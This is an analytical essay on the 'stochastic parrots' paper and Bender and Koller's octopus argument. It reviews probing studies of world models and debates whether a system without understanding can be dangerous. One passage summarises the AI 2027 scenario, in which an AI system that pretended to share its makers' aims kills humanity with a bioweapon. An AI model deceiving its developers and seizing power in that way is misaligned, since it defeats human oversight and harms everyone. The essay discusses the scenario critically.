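# The "stochastic parrots" critique as a reply to claims about AI risk

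## What did the "stochastic parrots" paper say?

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the costs and harms of building ever larger models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and "parrot" refers to speaking without understanding.

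People now use the phrase mostly to answer two claims about AI: that machines are close to human ability, and that they pose an existential risk, meaning that they could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bender, Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject both claims, arguing that language models understand nothing and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm already under way. The 2021 paper covers dangers such as energy use, skewed training data and mistranslation, but not extinction. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) quotes a remark Gebru made before the paper: "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was more worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

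### How a language model works

Developers train a language model to predict pieces of text, called tokens, which may be characters, words or parts of words. They start with a large collection of text and a program full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The program takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this guess with the token that really follows, then nudges the parameters so that the real one would have scored a little higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole is a product of such guesses:

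P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training pushes this product up for text that people actually wrote.

Models use the same mechanism to generate text. A user supplies an opening, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token, usually with some randomness. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again. The systems of 2020 were trained on text alone, without pictures or actions. Linguists would call this text linguistic form, the observable part of language as distinct from its meaning.

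Bender and colleagues trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949, and for decades engineers used small models of this type in speech recognition and translation software. Those models used only the last few words. The Transformer, a newer design, uses a much longer stretch, and it kept improving as developers added more text and parameters. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion in 2021.

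That growth prompted the paper. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. They wrote it in the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the best-known text generators and few people outside the field had read a page of machine-written prose. One of the paper's examples of misuse is a GPT-3 program that someone had used to post on Reddit that October.

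### The risks, in the paper's order

The first concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is the environmental harm from training large models. The computing used to train the largest deep learning models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. The authors pointed to the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, and to Sudan, where floods had affected 800,000 people. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic, so people in both countries would bear part of the climate damage and get little of the benefit.

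"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explained why training data scraped from the web leaves people out, even when it seems to include everyone. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links that people had posted on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. One widely used collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another. The paper recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than that budget could cover.

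Models pick up bias from such data. In one study the paper cites, BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Checking a model for bias is hard because the software that scores text for "toxicity" tends to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group.

Bender and colleagues also warned of wasted research effort, a risk that later retellings often leave out. Language models were scoring well on tests meant to measure understanding. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that the field might be learning little beyond how to pass tests.

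The last group of risks comes from readers assuming that fluent machine text expresses what a person meant. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so its readers took it for what he had said. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicts that such errors will be harder to notice as machine text gets longer and more fluent. It also cites researchers who got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and warns that an extremist group could use such text to fill a recruiting forum with little effort. The paper fairly freely mixes evidence of actual harm, such as the arrest, with forecasts based on demonstrations, such as the recruiting forum.

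### The passage behind the phrase

The parrot metaphor takes up about a paragraph of the paper. Bender and colleagues write that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They say the model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

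Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across. A person who writes "the bridge is out" usually wants somebody to stop driving. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output has no such intent behind it. Developers can steer a model towards a topic or a style, but a footnote distinguishes this from intent. According to the footnote, one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. That test concerns responsibility as much as how the model works, since a company could pass it by accepting liability without changing the model.

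The clause about a model of the world is the easiest to test, since researchers can look inside a trained network for representations of what its text describes. Some have since found such representations in certain settings. In *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defends the clause even for systems that can look things up. A chatbot with access to a timetable can report whether a train has left, but the timetable reaches the model as more text, so in Salvaggio's view the link to meaning is no closer than before.

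Salvaggio has more trouble with the clause about the reader. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" justifies it by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Taken literally, this is odd, because the web is full of people doing that. Salvaggio defends the claim by saying that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but lose the intent. Training on human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred, is a harder case. Salvaggio grants that an entire industry is tuning the resulting text to an imagined reader, but still doubts that the model imagines anyone.

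Both points seem right, so the paper's claim about the reader has to be judged separately from the reason it gave. Once developers train a model on readers' reactions, the 2021 reason no longer covers all of the training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model then represents the particular person it is answering or has only learned a manner that most raters like, because the training method alone doesn't settle this.

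The rest of the passage is about readers, who treat text as coming from somebody. Even when they don't know the author, they form a rough idea of who is speaking and what that person believes, and they use it to fill in what the words leave out. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that when one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of having understood is an illusion. People do read this way, which explains how they could mistake empty text for meaningful text. But they would read the same way if the text did have meaning behind it, so the habit alone cannot show that a model's output is empty.

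"Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the definition. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the sentence fits older models, which counted short word sequences, but not Transformers, which build rich internal representations. A commenter fairly replies that the paper's authors knew the difference and had described it a few pages earlier. One of the four authors has since explained that "parroting" meant reproducing small spans of text according to how likely they are to come next, not playing back stored passages.

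The parrot comparison is older than the paper. According to a column quoted in *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, "parrot" became a word for the bird in the 16th century and was soon also used for a person who repeats words without understanding them. In September 2020 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "randomized parrots" in an email. Russell is among the best-known people who warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, so someone on the other side of the later quarrel had made nearly the same comparison.

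### Google and the first critics

Many people heard of the paper before they could read it. In late November 2020, Simonite reports, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove her name and her team members' names. Gebru's manager read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws but was under orders not to give her a copy. By Gebru's account, the objections included that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own models to avoid the pitfalls it described. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and set up a more open process; otherwise, she would leave later. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately.

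Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the paper was not good enough and had not gone through the proper approval process. Simonite, however, writes that it had passed internal review without trouble. Mitchell then ran a script over her own work email to collect notes on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, citing violations of its code of conduct and the removal of confidential documents. The paper came out in March with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" as its fourth author. Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit three more collaborators who are not on the published author list.

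All this gave the paper a reputation for being explosive, but many AI researchers who read it at the time found it unremarkable, according to Simonite. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, starts with articles from December 2020, three months before the paper was published, and includes an April 2022 Bloomberg story about a Google paper that cited the work.

Yoav Goldberg's *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is the most useful early criticism of the paper, though he liked most of it and told people to read it. One of his two complaints was that the paper was wrong to focus on model size. Small models can also learn from bad data and waste energy, so a debate about size might leave people thinking that small models are safe. This is largely right, but Goldberg went too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns is about size. The paper cites evidence that larger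 models leak personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones.

Goldberg also complained that the paper takes a political side without saying so. Goldberg saw a case for language models that reflect language as people use it. A model trained on text without slurs cannot help a moderator find them, and a historian studying old newspapers wants their prejudices left in. In Goldberg's reading, the paper assumed that models should instead reflect how its authors think people ought to use language, from a North American and left-leaning standpoint. Several people objected in the comments that the section only describes what may happen if a model produces slurs or prejudiced language. Goldberg added a note accepting that most of the disagreement goes away on this reading. One of the objectors also repeated Bender's point that scraped web text is a poor sample of how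 people use language, which weakens the appeal to language "as it is".

Goldberg did not dispute that language models are stochastic parrots, and wrote in passing, "Smaller models are also stochastic parrots". Later critics have disputed it. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, says that the paper should have been at least two, one raising valid concerns about harm and the other making a claim about meaning that Gyges considers wrong. Separating them is sensible, because the Reddit figures and the list of banned words would be just as troubling if language models understood every word.

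### A description used as a premise

Mitchell and Bender, two of the paper's authors, both narrowed the phrase in 2026. Mitchell wrote in March that it describes language models, not whole AI systems. The difference matters more than it did in 2020. A current product may wrap a language model in search tools, filters and software that runs the code it writes, and an AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output changes other systems. Bender has a different reason to avoid calling "AI" a parrot. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, also narrows the phrase in *On Flocks*, suggesting "stochastic flocks" for systems made of several agents.

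In May 2026 Bender added that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. On that reading, the phrase may be accurate, but any conclusion about what language models will never do needs a further premise and evidence for that premise.

Bender skipped this step in a talk at Harvey Mudd College titled "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot", which The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. Describing a model as a stochastic parrot does not support this claim. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.99, the draw is still random, but it comes out right 99 times in 100. "By chance" could instead mean that nothing in the system aims at truth,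 which is closer to the 2021 paper, but how often the answers are wrong would still have to be measured. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that current models do contest and research mathematics at an expert level, which a toy with stock answers cannot do.

The same essay counts at least seven different claims that people make under the label, including that a model only tracks which words follow which, that it does not reason, that it cannot revise its beliefs, that it has no goals, and that nobody can hold it to account. Experiments can refute some of these, but the claim about accountability concerns a social role, so no gain in ability would affect it. The essay objects that a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another without saying so, because the phrase stays the same. This is a fault in how people use the label in arguments, and each claim still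 has to be judged separately.

The 2021 paper gives two reasons for its statement that no understanding takes place. The first is experimental evidence that the apparent understanding of BERT and related models fell away when researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. The second is an argument, which Bender published in 2020 with the linguist Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. If the argument is sound, it applies to every model trained on text alone, however large.

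## Does the octopus test show that language models cannot understand?

The octopus test is a story in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. The story illustrates an argument but cannot prove it, because Bender and Koller chose how it ends. The argument depends on a definition of meaning and a premise about what a learner can get from text.

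### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

On this definition, meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to evoke. Understanding is the process of recovering the intent from the expression. An intent may concern a real window, as in "Open the window!", but it may also concern a bank account, a file system or a world the speaker has imagined.

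A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays the same wherever people use the expression. Listeners first work out the standing meaning, then use the situation and their guesses about the speaker to reach the intent. Bender's lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), give an example of the difference between standing meaning and intent. A wonders aloud about taking an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, but B objects, "I didn't say that."

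With these definitions, the argument takes four steps:

1. To learn what a language means, a system must learn M, or at least C.
2. Both relations pair forms with things that are not forms.
3. A language model's training data contain only forms.
4. The data therefore carry too little signal for the model to learn either relation, however much text there is.

Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because a learner who has only one side of a set of pairs can sometimes work out something about the other side. Astronomers, for example, learned about gravity by watching the things it moves.

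### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or see the islands, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time learns to predict B's replies. This stage of the test assumes a lot in language models' favor, since O can listen for as long as it likes and notice which words appear in similar contexts. But O has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

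O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller accept that O could keep up convincing small talk, because such chat is mainly social and only has to be coherent. On their view, passing for a person in casual conversation does not show that a machine understands.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks for improvements. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build one and see what goes wrong. O has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be happy with the reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" later made the same point about readers of machine-generated text.

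Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A stock reply no longer works, and Bender and Koller say that O would fail the test here.

The bear attack is a poor choice of example. A good answer takes reasoning and inventiveness as well as a link between words and things, as Bender and Koller note in passing, so a failure wouldn't show which of these was missing. The octopus also has only two islanders' messages to learn from, while a model trained on much of the web can learn from the great deal people have written about bears, including park rangers' advice. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that a system without understanding in their sense can only memorise, but a system that had learned general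 rules from text wouldn't need to memorise every pair.

Bender and Koller also tried the question about the bear on GPT-2. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six and ten, among other answers. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". The broader claim proved wrong within months. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen put such prompts to GPT-3, another model trained on text alone. It got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

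Michael thinks that such retests miss the point, because the story was meant to illustrate what O lacks, not to serve as a diagnostic test. Bender said much the same in a conference chat that Michael quotes. That is a fair reading of the story, but the paper also predicts that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Koller agreed in the same chat that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a system. Michael points out that this prediction is weak, since it requires only that the system would fail some test, and no list of passed tests could refute that.

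### What counts as "form alone"?

Bender and Koller also give a cleaner example, without the bear. Suppose developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The developers then ask it to run a program and report the result. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the training data contain no examples of that function being applied. In a companion example, developers train a model on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

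Both tests are absurdly unfair, and they say so. The unfairness is supposed to show the reader what is missing from the data.

Colleagues objected that real Java code contains some of what is missing, because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it "to identify and interpret unit tests". In the slides for their conference talk, which Bender reused in the University of Washington course deck *Neural language models*, they rule out any understanding of unit tests from the start. They also exclude from their argument models trained on photographs paired with text, on dialogues with a record of which exchanges succeeded, or on sentence pairs labelled to show that one follows from the other.

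These allowances weaken the argument more than any clever answer about bears. A unit test is a string of characters like the rest of the file. If it counts as partial grounding, meaning a link between words and things outside text, then worked sums probably count too, and so do forum threads in which somebody follows instructions and reports what happened. The web is full of such text. The strict argument applies to a collection with all of it removed, and nobody trains a commercial model on that. Current chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, which looks a lot like the record of success that Bender and Koller allowed.

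### How much can text reveal?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the unit-test objection into mathematics. (Goldberg is the same Yoav Goldberg who criticised the parrots paper.) They call a statement that two expressions have the same value an assertion, and they imagine a learner that can ask for as many assertions as it likes. For expressions e and e′ in a context κ, it receives:

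ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in the context κ. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many questions about each expression, it can build representations that correctly show which expressions have the same value in every context. This is a weaker sense of understanding than Bender and Koller's, since the learner only has to identify which expressions have the same value, not connect them to the world.

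In some languages an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner always succeeds in such languages. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and represents the expression by that string's position. So two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

This can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of tiny programming languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and tests whether n is less than m. Suppose m is infinite and the learner asks about several values of n, the largest of which is n_q. Every answer is "true", as it would be if m were n_q + 1. The learner therefore builds the same representations in both cases, although the two languages disagree about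 every n above n_q, and this happens however many questions it asks.

The proof is correct, but it shows less about text than the paper's title suggests. Someone who could run these programs and watch them print "True" or "False" would have the same problem after any finite number of runs, whereas being able to look up m would help. The theorem also permits no errors. With an upper limit on n, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about log n questions. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. Their result rules out the claim that assertions are always enough, but how much a learner can understand from English text still has to be measured.

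Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object instead to the definition of meaning. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones, so nobody has in mind every object that the term could refer to. The concept depends on the stamp's role. Someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter, which someone else delivers. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, they also slightly changed the concept of a stamp. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model already has part of the meaning when its internal states are related to one another in the right way. Knowing that the model was trained on text isn't enough to tell whether they are, and the only way to find out is to examine them.

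Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can convey these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They cite work in which a text-trained model's representations of colour words matched the geometry of human colour perception fairly well.

Bender and Koller's account of meaning does not require physical referents, since the intents it describes can concern imaginary worlds. This answers Piantadosi and Hill's objection that the octopus test assumes reference determines meaning, which they support with meaningful terms that have no referents, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". On the rest, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks some of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and Bender and Koller concede that language models learn "some reflection of meaning". It is hard to see what experiment could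 distinguish a reflection of meaning from a part of it.

### Looking inside trained models

It is easier to test whether a model only memorises patterns. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid and flip the discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, written with a vocabulary of 60 arbitrary tokens, and no rules or description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's predictions were still illegal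 only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been repeating games from its training data.

Li and colleagues then looked for an internal world model, a representation inside the system that tracks the state of what its text describes. They used probes, which are small separate programs that read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. The best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. They then altered the activity so that the probe would report a different disc on one square, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. Errors fell from an average of 2.68 per position to 0.12, which showed that the model was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

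Linear probes had failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a linear representation. The first probes had classified each disc as black or white, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

None of this meets Bender and Koller's definition, because random moves express no intent. The moves also completely determine the position, so the board resembles what Bender and Koller call "deep syntax", structure they agree a system could learn from form. But the experiment undercuts their claim about memorising infinitely many replies. It also shows that a system trained only to predict the next token can have a model of its world, though that world is very small. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" included a model of the world among the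 things language models lack.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, came closer to the Java example. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid, turning it, moving it and making it pick up or drop markers. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The model never saw the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

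Probes could partly recover those unseen steps, including the robot's position and the direction it faced. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%. Because it might have computed the steps from a stored list of commands, Jin and Rinard retrained it on the same network activity with the commands' meanings changed. Swapping left and right lowered the score to 80.6%, and scrambling the meanings more thoroughly lowered it to 76.1%. If the network had stored only the commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to recover as the old. The drop is real but modest, and much of the 82.3% may still come from the probe's own computation.

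This result bears on Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests. The before-and-after grids serve as unit tests, so the experiment does not refute the Java example, which excludes them. But Bender and Koller had said that a developer would need to equip a learner to interpret such tests, and nobody equipped this one. In its abstract, the earlier *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* claimed that models "can learn meaning". Jin and Rinard later wrote, more carefully, that models can learn to represent the formal semantics of programs. On Bender and Koller's own account of what a program means, representing those semantics is partial progress toward understanding the program.

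More recent results are mixed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello work with several other language models and found that they also learned the layout of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of orbiting planets, which it learned to predict well. But when they adapted it to new physics problems, it failed to apply Newton's laws and behaved as if it had picked up shortcuts for each task. A model can therefore predict well without having a good world model, so researchers have to check each system separately.

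### Bender's later answers

In March 2025 Bender debated the question with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California. The museum billed the event, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), as a choice between "sparks" of true intelligence and "merely" stochastic parrots. The word "sparks" comes from a 2023 paper on which Bubeck was lead author, according to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). That paper judged GPT-4 by its performance on difficult and unfamiliar tasks. Bender uses a different standard, and a model could meet one and fail the other, so the audience did not really have to choose.

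The same mismatch came up again in February 2026, when *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes in *Nature*. It said that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Bender responded in a lecture eight days later. Her slides list the article as a new case of an argument that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made in a 2021 blog post, and that she had already criticised. He had compared language models to Deafblind people to show that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender replies that he cannot show that the models have inner lives or relationships, and that the comparison demeans disabled people by likening them to something that isn't human.

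That may well be right as a moral objection, but it leaves open how much a missing sense matters for learning concepts. Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains a better reply, stressing that children learn language by attending to things together with other people. In one study they cite, babies picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker but not from television. Helen Keller, whose writings Agüera y Arcas used, had the grounding that the octopus lacks, because her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named. None of this addresses the broader claim by Chen and colleagues about general intelligence.

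In May 2026, Bender conceded that models trained on both images and text may understand in an "extremely thin" sense. This follows from the 2020 definitions, because a captioned photograph links words to something outside language, though it gives little evidence of what a speaker wants. Since many current models take images as well as text, the argument from form alone no longer shows that these models understand nothing.

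Experiments can test how thin that understanding is and whether a given model keeps track of the things it describes when a problem is unfamiliar, but whether "understanding" ought to require recovering somebody's intent is a question of definition. In 2020 Bender and Koller wrote that if systems trained without any paired translations came to translate as well as those trained with them, this might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be so, but if a machine can translate accurately without understanding, then its lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to translate badly, and the same goes for any other task.

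## Can a system that does not understand still be dangerous?

Bender and Hanna have expanded the parrot description into a broader argument against claims that AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, first on a podcast and then in a book.

### The podcast and the book

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* began in 2022 with a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. The post, which took about an hour to read, was too long to answer, and Bender thought every paragraph was hype. Mitchell had suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction films, so Bender and Hanna went through the post on a livestream and made fun of it. They planned one hour, but needed more and kept going. They turned the same material into a book-length argument in *The AI Con* (2025).

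The show's name for a language model is "synthetic text extruding machine". Extruding means pushing something through a shaped opening, as a pasta maker does with dough, so the name suggests text that has the right shape but no meaning.

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term and prefer to ask what a product automates, such as bail decisions, face matching, film recommendations, translation or text generation. They worry that if a photo-sharpening tool and a chatbot are both called "AI", the success of each makes the other seem cleverer. This sensible warning rules out treating a program's success at predicting protein shapes as evidence of what a chatbot can do. It has less force against a single language model that translates, writes software and answers medical questions, because those abilities belong to one system.

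Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine with the full range of human abilities. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no short definition, and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by a profit of $100 billion. Anyone who forecasts AGI by a certain year ought to say which definition they mean. But nobody needs the term to describe a danger such as a program that can break into hospital computers.

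*The AI Con* opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna write that such numbers come from fantasy, not data. So wide a range does suggest that nobody had measured anything, but it doesn't support an answer of zero either. On page 156, they write of the doom scenarios that "the evidence is thin— we'd say even nonexistent". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney repeated this judgment in September 2026 in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, written for readers frightened by the latest warnings.

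### The hosts read *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. In one of two endings, a system that has only pretended to share its makers' aims kills off humanity with a biological weapon. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) spent most of an episode on the scenario that same month. Hanna did not want to debate people whose assumptions she found absurd, and Bender said the purpose was to ridicule them, but they also raised specific objections.

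Hanna questioned the story's computing figures, which are 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4 and 3 × 10²⁷, or 150 times as much, for OpenBrain's first agent. She saw no source for the estimate and thought Microsoft and others were already cutting back on data centres. *AI 2027* does link to background forecasts, which the hosts mention later but hardly examine.

Bender objected to the idea that machines were a few steps away from real programming. She thought it reduced a computer science degree to learning the syntax of programming languages, and left out testing, algorithm design and the rest of software engineering. Her objection is much less convincing now that coding agents are a standard product. Even Salvaggio, a critic of the industry, grants in *On Flocks* that "they do write code". Hanna also dismissed the story's account of automated research, which she said had little to do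 with how people do science.

Bender and Hanna were better on politics. In the story, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Hanna, who studies protest, replied that marches against the Iraq War drew 300,000, and that people protest about jobs and the economy, not about a technology in isolation. Bender pointed out that the story's president calmly weighs his advisers' options, even though the president in 2027 would be Donald Trump. Both objected to the story's portrayal of China as a nation of spies. Bender also found it telling that the superintelligence ends up sharing its writers' opinions about colonising space.

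None of these reasons to doubt the story as a forecast depends on whether a machine understands anything. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors invite doubters to read "behaves as if it understands" wherever the text has "understands", saying the story would be the same. Bender replied that it would not, because believing a machine's output is very different from recognising it as synthetic text.

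Bender is right about human readers. Someone who knows that a chatbot's medical advice is only likely-sounding text will treat it with more care. But OpenBrain's agents write programs, and computers run them. Unlike the islander, who supplied a meaning for the octopus's replies, a computer executes a command without supplying one, and it does so in the same way whether or not the command is synthetic text. Bender's answer depends on a person reading the output, and *AI 2027* is largely about systems that work without a human reader.

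### The missing premise

People who use "stochastic parrot" as an answer to AI risk often reason like this:

1. Language models handle only linguistic form.
2. So they understand nothing, in Bender and Koller's sense.
3. So they cannot cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion needs another premise, that causing a catastrophe takes understanding, or at least intent.

Bender has argued for the first two steps, though she now accepts that models trained on images as well as text may understand a little. Gebru asserts the second step. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), she said that chatbots fundamentally do not understand what they are saying, and that nothing developers have added since GPT-3 has changed the underlying mechanism. Hanna says on the podcast that a model's written-out reasoning is not thinking.

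None of the three states the missing premise in these works. They reject talk of catastrophe mainly for other reasons, such as vague terms and missing evidence. In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru describes telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. This fairly puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts such a machine, but a machine far less powerful than a god could still do enormous damage.

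The writer Dan Kagan-Kans, quoted in *On Flocks*, complained that because of the parrot idea, much of the intellectual left treats "fundamental questions about AI's capabilities, now and in the future" as settled. Salvaggio thinks this is unfair to serious critics, whose objections about hidden labour, waste and accountability never depended on the systems being useless. He admits that a lot of "lazy critique" does assume they are useless.

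The 2021 paper's own example is evidence against the missing premise that a system must understand to be dangerous. A system that lacked understanding mistranslated "good morning," and the error led to an arrest. The first chapter of *The AI Con* describes a far deadlier system, the Gospel, which the Israeli military used to choose bombing targets in Gaza much faster and to widen the range of buildings it could hit. Bender and Hanna blame the people who used it, and their account doesn't depend on the software understanding what it targeted.

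In Gebru's interview with The Paper, the interviewer asked about reports that an AI system on a US naval patrol had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Officers were preparing to board the ship when one of them found the error. Gebru called this a perfect illustration of a stochastic parrot. She said that two countries had almost gone to war over something a chatbot made up, and that a war would have put everyone's lives in danger. So by her account, a language model could help cause a catastrophe because it doesn't understand.

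A defender of the inference could use a narrower premise. A machine may be able to cause accidents without understanding anything, but it would have to plan to take control away from people and keep it, and perhaps planning requires understanding.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell has made a parrot comparison of his own, but he still warns about advanced AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he writes that what matters is "competence, not consciousness". A chess program, for example, can beat a human player without knowing what a king is.

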